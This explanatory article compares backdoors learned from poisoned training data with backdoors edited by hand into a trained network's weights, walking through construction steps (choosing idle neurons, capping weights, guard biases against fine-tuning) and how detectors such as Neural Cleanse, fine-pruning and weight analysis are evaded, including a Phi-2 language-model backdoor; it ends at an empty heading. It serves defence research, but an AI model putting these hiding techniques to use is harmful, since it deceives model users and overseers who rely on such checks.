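# Are Backdoors Edited into a Neural Network Harder to Detect than Backdoors Learned from Poisoned Data?

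## Two ways a backdoor gets into a network, and how defenders look for it

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a small patch in an image or an odd word in a text. The network behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. Research on backdoors grew rapidly from 2017, by which time many users were paying others to train their networks or downloading trained ones from public collections. Whoever supplies such a network can plant a backdoor either by training the network on data that includes doctored examples or by directly changing the internal numbers of a network that already works. Researchers designed most defences for backdoors learned from doctored data. Whether those defences also find a backdoor written in by hand depends largely on what counts as finding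 it.

### One patch, two routes

A simple example is a small network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images. The network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each layer consists of neurons, which multiply the values they receive by their weights, add a constant and apply a simple non-linear function. Their outputs are called activations. The last layer produces one score per digit, and the digit with the highest score is the network's answer.

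Training finds the weights by gradient descent. A program measures the network's error (the loss) on some labelled examples, works out which way to change each weight to reduce that error, moves all the weights a small step that way, and repeats this many times.

Suppose the trigger is a white square of 4 × 4 pixels in the lower right corner, and the attacker wants the network to classify every image with the square as "0". The first way to do this is to stamp the square on a share of the training images, label them "0" and train as usual, which produces a learned backdoor. Gradient descent reduces the error on ordinary and stamped images together, and a detector for the square forms somewhere in the weights without anyone choosing where.

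On the second route, the attacker starts with a trained, clean network and changes chosen weights until a chain of neurons links the corner patch to the score for "0". This hand-edited backdoor is made without training on stamped images. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) built both versions of this digit reader in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. The clean and poisoned networks each read 97% of ordinary test images correctly, and the edited one read 95%. Both backdoored networks answered "0" on 100% of the images with the square.

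Those two percentages appear in almost every study of backdoors. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs, without the trigger, that the network gets right. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the network produces the attacker's chosen output. This rate needs a baseline, because a strong trigger can push even a clean network, one with no backdoor, towards the target. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, therefore applied their triggers to clean networks too. One clean network that reads house numbers gave the target class on 28.6% of triggered images on average, against 75.5% for the backdoored version.

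*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the poisoning route. In one experiment, they stamped a pattern of bright pixels in the same corner of each image they poisoned and relabelled the digit as the next one up. The backdoored network mislabelled more than 99% of stamped images. On clean images its error rate was 0.48%, slightly below the 0.50% of a network trained without the poisoned data, so a customer who checked it on held-out clean images would have accepted it.

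Gu and colleagues also examined the networks' internals and found that the digit network had learned filters in its first layer that responded specifically to the trigger. A larger network for US traffic signs, with a sticker as its trigger, had no such filters, but three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer were active only when the sticker was present. So a learned backdoor can be quite concentrated, even though training could have spread it over the whole network.

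### The methods in between

Some attacks fall between poisoning the data and editing the network by hand. In the one closest to data poisoning, the attacker leaves the training examples alone and adds a term to the loss function in the training code, so that gradient descent installs the backdoor while the network learns its ordinary task.

Gradient-guided edits start from a finished network and use gradients to decide what to change. In *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, Garg, Kumar and colleagues (2020) searched for changes that add a backdoor but preserve the original predictions on other inputs, and they capped how far any single weight could move. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) changed fewer than 6,000 of the 2.78 billion parameters in the language model Phi-2, or about 0.0002%. This was enough to make the model print a short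 marker text in response to the trigger.

With hand edits, the attacker sets the new weight values by their own rules, though they may still use gradients to design the trigger. The architectural backdoor, at the far end of the scale, lies in the network's structure rather than its weight values. Gu and colleagues sketched the idea in 2017 as a second network that runs in parallel and detects the trigger, but set it aside because in their scenario the customer specifies the structure.

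Real attacks can fall at more than one point on this scale. Gu and colleagues allowed their attacker to set parameters by hand, and in one experiment they took a learned backdoor and multiplied the weights feeding its trigger neurons by up to 100. After a user had retrained the network for Swedish traffic signs, accuracy on triggered images was 61.6% without multiplication and 30.8% with the weights multiplied by 100. The multiplication also lowered accuracy on clean images, from 74.9% to 59.4%.

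Researchers also classify backdoor attacks in different ways. In *SoK*, a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) distinguish poisoned data, poisoned code and altered weights. Choudhary and colleagues group attacks by how much control the attacker has, so they put altered training procedures and altered weights together as "supply-chain" attacks.

Whether a backdoor changes many weights or few is a separate distinction that is easy to confuse with this one. Both of the gradient-guided edits above start from a trained network, but Garg and colleagues limited the size of each change, while Tanveer limited the number of changes. A detector that looks for a handful of extreme values might catch an edit like Tanveer's and miss one like Garg and colleagues', and it would be wrong to attribute that difference to whether the backdoor was trained or edited in.

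In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) trained six backdoored networks a little further on clean images. Four had learned their backdoors from data poisoned with the BadNets method, and their attack success rates stayed above 93%. The other two were made with the Trojan Attack, which designs a trigger to excite a few chosen neurons and then retrains the network around those neurons. Their attack success rates fell from 99.9% to 10.91% and from 97.6% to 0%.

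Gradient descent set the weights in all six networks, so this result does not show that tampering with a finished network is easier to undo than poisoning. Wang and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because the Trojan Attack retunes specific neurons, while BadNets updates every layer. But the Trojan networks also had larger triggers (7% of the image, against roughly 1%) and came from a different face-recognition model, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of retuning specific neurons.

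### Three families of defence

Some defences screen the training data or change the training process. A hand edit made after training bypasses these because there are no poisoned examples to screen. Defences that work on a finished network allow a fairer comparison. They make up nearly 60% of the defences in the survey by Abad and colleagues, and three families of them are relevant here.

| Family | What the defender does | What it requires |
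|---|---|---|
| Weight analysis | Looks for a backdoor in the parameter values themselves | The weights, and for some methods a reference model or a collection of other networks |
| Trigger reconstruction | Searches for an input pattern that activates a suspected backdoor | The network, usually with access to its gradients, and some clean inputs |
| Fine-tuning defence | Trains the network further to erase any backdoor | The weights, clean examples and computing time |

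A defender who has a reference model, which is a trusted clean version of the same network, can subtract its weights from those of the suspect network and examine the difference. Tanveer's altered Phi-2 behaved almost exactly like the original on eight test prompts, but subtracting the weights revealed a large outlier. A separate spectral check, which examines the overall structure of a block of weights, flagged only one of the two blocks that Tanveer had modified. However, many users have no trusted clean copy, and those who do could often just use it instead.

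Abad and colleagues point out that many defences assume access to clean training data, which people who download a model from a public collection rarely have. They add that other defences need auxiliary models, which someone must first train, often from scratch.

### How Neural Cleanse reconstructs a trigger

Neural Cleanse, Wang and colleagues' detector, is the standard example of trigger reconstruction. It relies on the idea that making a clean network classify every image as "0" should take a large alteration to the images, whereas a small patch is enough if the network has a backdoor that leads to "0".

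The detector describes a candidate trigger by two things: a pattern Δ, which holds pixel colours, and a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel and controls how much of the pattern shows. Applied to an image x, they give

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For each possible target class t, the detector then uses gradient descent on m and Δ, with the network's weights fixed, to find

minimum over m and Δ of: loss(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|, for x in a set of clean images

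Here f is the network, and the loss is small when the network assigns the altered images to class t. The term |m| is the sum of all the mask values, so it penalises large triggers, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. The program adjusts λ during the search so that the candidate trigger still sends more than 99% of the images to class t. The search produces one mask size per class.

The next step is an outlier test. Suppose the ten digit classes have mask sizes of 12, 58, 61, 64, 66, 70, 73, 75, 80 and 85. The median is 68. The distances from it are 56, 10, 7, 4, 2, 2, 5, 7, 12 and 17, and their median is 7. Multiplying by 1.4826, which puts the figure on the scale of a standard deviation for normally distributed data, gives about 10.4. The class with mask size 12 therefore has an anomaly index of 56 / 10.4, or about 5.4. Wang and colleagues flag any class whose mask is smaller than the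 median and whose index is above 2, so they would flag this one.

If the smallest mask had been 50 instead of 12, the index would be about 1.7 and the network would pass. The method can therefore miss large triggers. Wang and colleagues found this on a German traffic-sign network, where classes with square triggers larger than 14 × 14 pixels could not be distinguished from clean ones. Within its assumptions, the method did well. All six of their backdoored networks had an index above 3, and all the matching clean networks stayed below 2. For the MNIST network with a 4 × 4 trigger, whose true mask size is 16, the search returned a mask of size 12.00 in the right corner.

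### What fine-tuning and fine-pruning do

A defender can also fine-tune the network on clean examples, without searching for the backdoor, in the hope that the weights will drift away from it. This often fails because the gradient update to a weight depends on both the activation entering it and the error signal that comes back through the neuron it feeds. If a backdoor neuron outputs zero on every clean image, the weights leading out of it receive no activation and, in the usual kind of network, the weights leading into it receive no error signal, so neither set changes. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) similarly argues that training on clean data gives no incentive to change those weights.

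Their remedy, fine-pruning, first deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, then fine-tunes the remaining network on clean data, which also restores some of the accuracy lost in the deletion. An attacker who expects the pruning can put the backdoor in neurons that clean inputs also use, but the fine-tuning then updates those neurons' weights. However, Wang and colleagues found that fine-pruning rapidly damaged one of their traffic-sign networks. Hong and colleagues note that fine-tuning alone must eventually succeed, since enough of it amounts to training from scratch, which the user was trying to avoid.

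### Four things "detectable" can mean

The weakest claim is that a defender can tell that a network has a backdoor. This takes only a yes-or-no answer for the whole network, and a defender can correctly answer yes while getting the details wrong. On a face-recognition network with 1,283 people, for example, Neural Cleanse flagged the true target but also 23 people who were not targets.

A search can find a trigger that works without recovering the attacker's trigger, because the two need not look alike. In one network backdoored with the Trojan Attack, the attacker's trigger had a mask size of 3,481, but the search found a mask of size 311, in another part of the image, that activated the same backdoor.

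Recovering the full trigger rule means knowing every input that activates the backdoor. Wang and colleagues planted nine square triggers at different positions, all with the same target class, and a single run of their method found one. A trigger can also affect images from only one class, in which case the basic search over target classes may miss it. To find such triggers, Wang and colleagues had to search over pairs of source and target classes.

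The last task is removing the behaviour. Fine-tuning can remove a backdoor that nobody has detected, but a defender who has reconstructed a trigger may still fail to remove the backdoor. Wang and colleagues used the reconstructed trigger for a Trojan Attack network to choose which neurons to delete. After they deleted 30% of the neurons, the reconstructed trigger worked on only 10.1% of images, so a defender who tested only that trigger would have thought the network was nearly clean. The attacker's original trigger still worked on 87.3% of images.

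### Counting false alarms

For the yes-or-no task, a detection rate means little by itself, because a detector that flags every network catches every backdoor. So Choudhary and colleagues report the distinguishing advantage, which is the absolute difference between the true positive rate (the share of backdoored networks flagged) and the false positive rate (the share of clean networks flagged). A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.

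False positives matter even more because backdoored networks are presumably rare. Suppose a public collection of 10,000 networks contains ten backdoored ones. A detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% has a high advantage, 0.8, but it would flag 999 clean networks along with nine backdoored ones.

Choudhary and colleagues ran three detectors on backdoored networks and on clean counterparts with harmless random noise in their weights. In one setting, the detector FeatureRE flagged all ten backdoored networks and all ten clean ones, so its advantage, the absolute difference between the two flagging rates, was 0. Neural Cleanse flagged between 10% and 70% of the clean networks, depending on the setting. Small advantages can arise by chance, since with ten networks on each side, a detector that flags each network with 30% probability would show an average advantage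 of about 0.16. Because the advantage is an absolute value, it is also positive when a detector flags more clean networks than backdoored ones.

The result can also depend on which labels count as an alarm. Tanveer's scanner, tried on 22 models during its development, labelled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". It also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious". The advantage is 0.8 if only "backdoored" counts as an alarm, but zero if "suspicious" counts too.

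Abad and colleagues surveyed 183 papers and found that most do not discuss what a defence does when there is no backdoor. They also found that more than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, both collections of small images.

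## How a backdoor is written into the weights by hand

An attacker who edits a trained network has to make some neurons respond to the trigger and make their response raise the score of the target class, which gradient descent does automatically when a network is trained on poisoned data. Dumford and Scheirer (2018), in *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations*, altered a trained network's weights in many ways and searched for a version that accepted chosen impostors while its accuracy on other inputs barely changed. Hong and colleagues instead built the link from trigger to target step by step. They relied on the fact that a single neuron can act as a logic gate, so an attacker with enough neurons can write any rule.

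### A rule made from two neurons

The neurons in this example use a function called ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Take two pixels, x1 and x2, each either 0 (black) or 1 (white), and let the trigger be "not x1 and x2", meaning that x1 is black and x2 is white. This is a tiny version of the checkerboard pattern that Hong and colleagues used as one of their triggers. Two neurons can detect it:

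h1 = ReLU(1 − x1)

h2 = ReLU(h1 + x2 − 1)

Neuron h1 is a NOT gate, and h2 is an AND gate because it outputs zero unless its inputs add up to more than 1. The network then adds 10 · h2 to the target class's score, or logit.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | Added to the target logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the target is "0", and the network would normally give an image a score of 8 for "7" and 1 for "0". With the trigger present, the score for "0" rises to 11, so the network answers "0" instead of "7". The circuit adds exactly zero for the other three inputs, so no test on those inputs can reveal it.

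With grey pixels between 0 and 1, the two ones cancel and h2 becomes ReLU(x2 − x1), so a single neuron could replace both. Because different sets of weights can produce identical behaviour, a defender analysing the weights cannot simply look for one telltale arrangement.

### Finding room in a trained network

Any neuron in a trained network may matter to the ordinary task, so Hong and colleagues first test the neurons one at a time. They set a neuron's output to zero and measure the network's accuracy on about 100 ordinary images. Neurons whose removal doesn't lower accuracy become candidates for editing. The attacker needs these images for the test, but not the original training data.

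The test is rough. A neuron that matters for 1% of images would show no effect in about 37% of 100-image samples. Because the test removes neurons one at a time, it can also pass two neurons that each compensate for the loss of the other, even though removing both would do harm.

Next, the attacker compares the candidate neurons' activations on clean images with their activations on the same images plus the trigger. Hong and colleagues observe that some neurons in ordinary networks already correlate with seemingly arbitrary patterns, usually with little effect on the network's answer, and the attacker can amplify these correlations. Hong and colleagues fit a normal curve to each of a neuron's two sets of activations and define the neuron's separation as 1 minus the area where the curves overlap.

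Suppose a neuron's activations have a mean of 2 on clean images and 3 on triggered ones, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. The two distributions overlap by 32%, so the separation is 0.68. Hong and colleagues aim for more than 0.99, which would require raising the triggered mean to about 4.6.

The attacker enlarges the neuron's incoming weights from neurons in the previous layer that already respond to the trigger, and sometimes shrinks the others. Multiplying all the incoming weights by the same factor would not help, since it would stretch both curves equally. If one of the earlier neurons responds less to triggered images than to clean ones, the attacker flips the sign of the weight leading out of it, as in the NOT gate. The attacker repeats this layer by layer to build a chain of neurons, then completes the backdoor by enlarging the weights from the last neurons in the chain to the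 target logit.

Image networks usually begin with convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. A filter that contains the trigger's pattern responds strongly to the trigger, so the attacker can overwrite a few filters with copies of that pattern. For deeper networks, Hong and colleagues leave the filters unchanged and use gradients to adjust the trigger until the inner neurons respond to it more distinctly, though the attacker still sets the weights by hand.

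### Keeping the edited weights in range

The toy circuit is flawed because its weight of 10 may be far larger than any other weight in its layer. Hong and colleagues therefore keep every edited weight at or below the largest value already in the layer.

This limit barely hinders the attacker, because a neuron adds up many inputs. Suppose a layer has 10,000 weights, normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. The largest will be around 0.19. If the trigger is a white square of 4 × 4 pixels and the attacker sets the 16 weights from those pixels to 0.15, the square adds 2.4 to the neuron's input, although each weight is within the layer's usual range.

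A defender who checks only for extreme values will find nothing. But only about 13 weights in this layer should naturally exceed 0.15, scattered over many neurons, so a defender who counted them for each neuron would easily notice 16 leading into one. Hong and colleagues also describe the limit only for weights, not for biases (the constants that neurons add to their weighted inputs), and their method can make some biases strongly negative.

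### The guard bias

The negative biases are there to protect the backdoor from fine-tuning. Hong and colleagues call them guard biases, and set each one to

bias = −μ − k · σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's clean activations, and k is a number between roughly 1 and 3. With the example neuron's clean mean of 2 and standard deviation of 0.5, k = 3 gives a bias of −2 − 1.5 = −3.5. The neuron then produces a non-zero output only for clean images that were more than three standard deviations above the mean.

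| k | Guard bias | Clean images that still activate the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.0 | 50% |
| 1 | −2.5 | 16% |
| 2 | −3.0 | 2.3% |
| 3 | −3.5 | 0.1% |

This makes fine-tuning less effective because an image that leaves the neuron inactive changes none of the weights leading into or out of it. The incoming weights don't change because their gradient is multiplied by the slope of ReLU, which is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive.

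With a bias of −3.5, this neuron has a non-zero gradient on only about 0.1% of clean images. If the defender fine-tunes in batches of 128 images, about 84% of the batches will contain no image that changes the neuron's weights. Without the guard bias, almost every image would change them.

The bias also weakens the response to the trigger. If the triggered activations have a mean of 4.6, subtracting 3.5 leaves an average of 1.1, and the neuron is inactive on about 1.4% of triggered images. An attacker who has widened the gap between clean and triggered activations can use a larger negative bias and still have the neuron respond to the trigger.

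The protection is incomplete because fine-tuning can still change the inputs to the silenced neuron. Earlier neurons usually feed other neurons too, and they receive gradients through those. Hong and colleagues argue that the gradients for the preceding layers vanish as well, but this is true only of the error signal that would pass back through the silenced neuron. If the silenced neuron's clean mean drifted from 2 to 2.75, about 7% of clean images would activate it again and fine-tuning would start to change its weights.

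A defender can also activate the neuron by adding deliberately harmful noise to the neurons' weights and biases, as the method in *BAN* (2024) does during fine-tuning. If the noise shrank the example bias by 40%, from −3.5 to −2.1, about 42% of clean images would activate the neuron.

Learned backdoors can have the same protection by accident, which is why fine-pruning deletes inactive neurons first. A guard bias also creates inactive neurons. Fine-pruning deletes filters from the last convolutional layer, so Hong and colleagues evade it by setting guard biases in the later, fully connected layers and choosing convolutional filters that survive pruning. A defender would be more likely to find the guarded neurons by pruning the fully connected layers.

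Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Lazare, veni foras* that nearly idle neurons can also be reused in language models. But many of these models use a smoother function than ReLU that approaches zero without reaching it, so the neurons still produce small outputs.

### What each attacker controls

An attacker who poisons the training data chooses the trigger, the labels and the share of examples to alter. Gradient descent then determines which weights encode the backdoor, how large they become and whether the neurons involved stay inactive on clean inputs. An attacker who edits the weights by hand controls all of this and can design the edits to evade a particular detector.

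*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) studies poisoning in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The model is a single neuron that can respond to the square of its input in one direction, and a coefficient β sets the strength of that response. The attacker chooses only the fraction of poisoned examples, π, and the trigger's strength, α.

Training sets β to zero when the data contains no poison. If the data contains a little poison and the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the two classes, β grows in proportion to π · α², so training itself creates a trigger detector. The detector's effect on a triggered input grows in proportion to π · α⁴, so doubling the trigger strength multiplies the effect by 16 until it begins to level off.

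The exact solution assumes that the neuron already uses the best direction for detecting the trigger. When Seddik and Seddik also trained the direction by gradient descent, its overlap with the trigger reached 60% to 95% of the maximum. An attacker who relies on training can therefore make a detector likely to form, but cannot directly set its weights.

Direct edits can also change far fewer parameters than poisoned fine-tuning. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026) compared poisoned fine-tuning with direct edits made by language models. In a small digit-recognition network with about 235,000 parameters, poisoned fine-tuning changed 91% of them, while the smallest successful edit changed six. Across the paper's three target networks, poisoning changed between 91% and more than 99.99% of parameters, while the most successful language model's edits changed at most 0.75%.

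Fine-tuning the digit reader on clean data changed 90% of its parameters, so a widespread change is not itself a sign of poisoning. A learned backdoor is mixed in with the other changes training makes, while a hand edit is concentrated in a few places. A defender can find those places easily by comparing the model with a reference model, but without one has to search for them among many ordinary weights.

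### Four predictions

Hong and colleagues designed their procedure around four problems they expected anyone editing a trained network to face. Each problem implies a testable prediction.

The edit may damage the network's performance on clean inputs. If so, hand-edited networks should be somewhat less accurate on those inputs than networks trained on poisoned data, especially when they have few spare neurons. Changing fewer weights does not necessarily prevent this. In experiments by Wang, Lu and Li, the successful edit that changed the fewest parameters of an image classifier reduced its accuracy the most, from 92% to 69%.

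If the changes are small, fine-tuning or random noise may erase them. Hong and colleagues give the attack by Garg and colleagues as the example. Garg and colleagues found that their backdoor in a film-review classifier worked on 92% of triggered sentences when each weight could change by at most 0.01, but on 52%, about chance, when the limit was 0.001. Garg and colleagues also point out that such small changes could pass for the rounding errors from storing a network at lower precision.

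But edits small enough to resemble rounding errors should also be easier for random noise to cancel than larger ones. In the example layer, raising each of the 16 patch weights by 0.005 adds 0.08 to the neuron's input when the square is present. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 on each weight typically shifts that input by 0.08 as well, so it could cancel the edit. The same noise would hardly affect the version with weights of 0.15, which adds 2.4.

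Large changes may instead stand out in the weights. *TBT* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) describes an attack that flips 84 bits out of the 88 million that store an image classifier, after which 92% of test images are assigned to the target class when the trigger is present. So few flips can be enough because flipping the leading bit of an 8-bit number changes it by half its range. Weight analysis should catch edits like these more easily than edits that stay within a layer's usual values. The attacker has to find a size between the two extremes, and the range of sizes that would work has to be determined by experiment.

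Finally, a hand-edited network may have some other signature that a detector can exploit. But Hong and colleagues expect hand-edited backdoors to be harder to find by trigger reconstruction. They suggest that poisoned training teaches the network a strong link between the trigger and the target output, which a search over inputs can find easily, whereas their own edits leave much less for the search to find.

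The toy circuit shows one way this could happen. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the input to h2 is −1, so slightly changing either pixel does not affect the target logit, and the gradient gives a search no direction toward the backdoor. A guard bias creates the same kind of flat region around clean images, but so would the silent neurons in some learned backdoors. If hand-edited backdoors do prove harder to reconstruct, the cause may therefore be that their neurons are silent on clean inputs, not that they were made without training. *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (2024) offers proofs that, under certain assumptions, several defences cannot detect its edit of a few parameters.

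## Side-by-side experiments on image classifiers

In a 2022 NeurIPS paper, Hong and colleagues checked these predictions by installing the same kinds of backdoor both ways and running defences on the resulting networks. They tested only small image classifiers, so their numbers may not carry over to large modern models. On several tests, the edited backdoors were much harder to find than the learned ones. It is less clear how much of this difference comes from editing itself, because the researchers took steps to hide only the edited backdoors.

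### How closely the two sets of networks match

The experiments used four image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs of house numbers (SVHN), small colour photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) and celebrity faces (PubFigs). The simplest networks were fully connected, with 32 neurons in the hidden layer for MNIST and 256 for SVHN. The others were convolutional, including ResNet18 for CIFAR-10 and a larger network for PubFigs.

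The triggers were a solid square, a checkerboard and a patch of random pixels, each 4 × 4 pixels in the lower right corner, plus a watermark. Hong and colleagues poisoned 5% to 20% of the training images to create the learned backdoors, always with "0" as the target. They needed only 50 to 250 images to guide the changes for the edited backdoors.

In seven of 13 matched pairs, the edited network was one to three percentage points less accurate on clean images than the poisoned one. In the other six, it was at least as accurate. Some of the expected damage to accuracy therefore appeared, but it was small enough that a customer with no clean copy for comparison would hardly notice it. Every edited backdoor worked on at least 96% of triggered images.

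In these pairs, the poisoner did nothing to hide the backdoor, while the editor capped the weights, set guard biases and, in some networks, chose convolutional filters that survive pruning. For the CIFAR-10 convolutional networks and the face network, the editor also adjusted the trigger's pixels to suit the network.

The editor could also start again whenever a defence detected the backdoor. An edit took a few minutes on the smaller networks and an hour on the face network, and Hong and colleagues estimate that fewer than ten attempts are enough to get past existing defences. A poisoner would have to retrain the network for each attempt. Speed is a real advantage of editing, but a patient poisoner could adapt too, so a gap in the results may reflect adaptation rather than the method used to insert the backdoor.

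### Reading the weights

Hong and colleagues checked whether their edits stood out by plotting histograms of the weights in each layer of a clean, a poisoned and an edited version of the fully connected house-number network. They chose this network because its edit changed the largest share of the weights. In all three versions, the weights closely followed a normal curve.

A rough calculation shows why such an edit would not show up in a histogram. The first layer connects 32 × 32 pixels in three colours to 256 neurons, so it has about 786,000 weights. A 4 × 4 trigger covers 48 of each neuron's 3,072 inputs. If the attacker changes those 48 weights in a tenth of the neurons, about 1,200 weights change, or 0.16% of the layer, and all of them stay within the usual range.

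Hong and colleagues compared the curves by eye and reported no error rate for any detector, so they ruled out only a crude form of weight analysis. They add that the networks would be hard to tell apart even for a defender who knows a clean model. That is true if the defender compares histograms, which discard the position of each weight. But subtracting the weights of the exact network the attacker started from would immediately expose the edit. A network trained from scratch on poisoned data has no such original, so the edited backdoor is easier to find with this check.

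Random noise did not erase the backdoors that Hong and colleagues edited into networks, although they had expected it to erase very small edits. When they added enough noise to lower a network's accuracy by 5%, the backdoors still worked on at least 98% of triggered images. When they instead clipped the largest weights until accuracy fell by the same amount, the backdoors worked on 86% to 100% of triggered images. They do not report either test for poisoned networks, so it is unclear whether learned backdoors would survive equally well.

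### Searching for the trigger

The largest differences came from trigger reconstruction. Hong and colleagues used a search that Sun, Agarwal and Kolter had developed for poisoned classifiers. It uses the network's gradients to alter each of 16 test images in 100 small steps, so that the network misclassifies it. For convolutional networks, Hong and colleagues added a denoiser to keep the search from settling on changes too faint for people to see. They then cut a 4 × 4 patch out of the altered images, pasted it onto every test image and counted how often the network classified the result as "0".

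| Network | Images | Trigger | Learned backdoor | Edited backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | SVHN | Square | 97% | 19% |
| Fully connected | SVHN | Checkerboard | 84% | 18% |
| Fully connected | SVHN | Random | 70% | 19% |
| Fully connected | CIFAR-10 | Square | 44% | 13% |
| Fully connected | CIFAR-10 | Checkerboard | 65% | 13% |
| Fully connected | CIFAR-10 | Random | 91% | 13% |
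| Convolutional | SVHN | Checkerboard | 47% | 23% |
| Convolutional | SVHN | Random | 44% | 20% |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | Checkerboard | 18% | 16% |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | Random | 14% | 15% |

In the fully connected networks, patches recovered from poisoned versions usually worked as triggers, while those recovered from edited versions hardly worked. Their 13% success rate on CIFAR-10 is close to what a useless patch would score, because a tenth of the test images already show the target class.

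The gap is smaller in the convolutional networks trained on house numbers. For the learned backdoors in these networks, Hong and colleagues report 44% and 47% in their table but about 27% in their text. If the lower figure is right, the two kinds of backdoor barely differ there. On CIFAR-10 there is no gap because the search failed on both kinds, so we can't tell from that result whether editing hides a backdoor in such a network.

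The paper's test on fully connected networks comes closest to isolating the effect of the installation method, since the edited and poisoned networks shared the same data, design, trigger and search. However, the editor had also silenced the neurons on clean images, which could explain the gap by itself. The test also lacks clean networks, so one cannot tell whether a patch that works 19% of the time would reveal an edited network or could be found in any network. Cutting out the right 4 × 4 patch is also much easier for an experimenter who knows the trigger's size.

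### Getting past Neural Cleanse

The Neural Cleanse results are weaker evidence. Hong and colleagues ran this detector five times on each of several edited MNIST networks, whose checkerboard triggers differed in size. When the checkerboard was larger than 12 × 12 pixels, the detector flagged the networks in at most 10% of runs, although the backdoor worked on more than 98% of triggered images. But a 12 × 12 patch covers 18% of an MNIST image, and Neural Cleanse also misses large triggers in poisoned networks.

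The other way to evade the detector was to make the backdoor less reliable. With an 8 × 8 trigger, lowering the attack success rate to 93% brought the detection rate to zero. The attacker's trigger then falls short of the 99% success rate that Neural Cleanse requires of a candidate, so the search has to add pixels until the mask no longer looks small. Evasion with the original 4 × 4 trigger required a much larger reduction in the attack success rate, of 46%.

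A poisoner can also easily use a bigger patch, or make the network respond to the trigger less reliably by leaving the correct label on some of the stamped images. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu and Koffas, 2025) describes an existing poisoning attack, Adap-patch, that includes such correctly labelled images to avoid detection. Hong and colleagues give no detection rates for poisoned networks with the same large or unreliable triggers, so their Neural Cleanse results don't show whether editing a backdoor into a network makes it harder to detect than poisoning does.

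Their test of DF-TND, a detector that needs no clean images, has the same gap. DF-TND failed to flag their edited CIFAR-10 networks, but they don't report how it did on poisoned ones. In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) later ran DF-TND on 180 CIFAR-10 networks whose backdoors came from training, and it flagged only 20% of them. DF-TND is therefore likely to miss either kind of backdoor.

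### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly, using the network's gradients, so that the network misclassifies it. A poisoned network might misclassify such images as the target class more often, because training has made that class easy to reach. Hong and colleagues trained 20 clean networks on house numbers and 20 on CIFAR-10, then backdoored ten of each set by poisoning and ten by editing. The misclassified images fell disproportionately into the target class on the poisoned networks but not on the edited ones.

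This test covers more networks than the others, and it doesn't require the defender to know the trigger. But Hong and colleagues show only the average share of errors per class. A defender would also need to know how often a single clean network shows a similar bias by chance.

Hong and colleagues also noticed that the edited networks resisted adversarial examples better than the poisoned ones. Fully connected networks on house numbers classified 13% of the altered images correctly after poisoning and 37% to 39% after editing. The difference was larger for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, which classified 15% correctly after poisoning and 61% or 62% after editing. They warn that this resistance could give a customer false confidence in an edited network.

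Unusual resistance to adversarial examples could also reveal that a network was edited by hand. Hong and colleagues expected that such networks might carry some signature of their own. They give no figures for clean networks, but if those also score near 15%, a network that scores 62% without any training for robustness should look suspicious. The difference also complicates the reconstruction results, because reconstruction and the adversarial-example test both depend on gradients. If gradients are a poorer guide everywhere in an edited network, a search that follows them will work poorly whatever shape the backdoor has.

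### Curvature

Another test measured how sharply the loss curves around the network's current weights, using the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss function's second derivatives. This eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most, and it is typically large on data that the network has trained on. A network trained on stamped images should therefore show high curvature on both stamped and clean images, while an edited network, which never trained on stamped images, should show it only on clean ones.

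Hong and colleagues computed the value 100 times, each time on 128 random images, for five pairs of fully connected networks. The prediction held for the house-number networks with a checkerboard trigger. The poisoned network averaged 32.8 on clean images and 33.0 on stamped ones, while the edited network averaged 34.1 and 10.6. But with the square trigger, the value fell by a similar amount on stamped images in both networks, from 30.9 to 15.3 in the poisoned one and from 33.9 to 17.9 in the edited one. Hong and colleagues suspect this is because similar squares already occur in some of the training images. Only the two poisoned networks with checkerboard triggers had closely matching values on clean and stamped images, so a defender who looked for a match would have missed three of the five learned backdoors.

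Fine-tuning the networks before measuring curvature changed the results again. In the MNIST networks with a checkerboard trigger, the edited network's curvature on stamped images rose from 0.75 to 2.51, close to its 2.41 on clean images, while the poisoned network's fell from 2.87 to 1.52. A defender looking for similar curvature on stamped and clean images would now have flagged the edited network and passed the poisoned one.

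The comparison isolates the method of installation fairly well, since the editor did not try to control curvature directly. The curvature test is nearly useless as a defence because it requires the trigger, and anyone who has the trigger can simply stamp it on a few images and see whether the network's outputs change.

### Removing the backdoor

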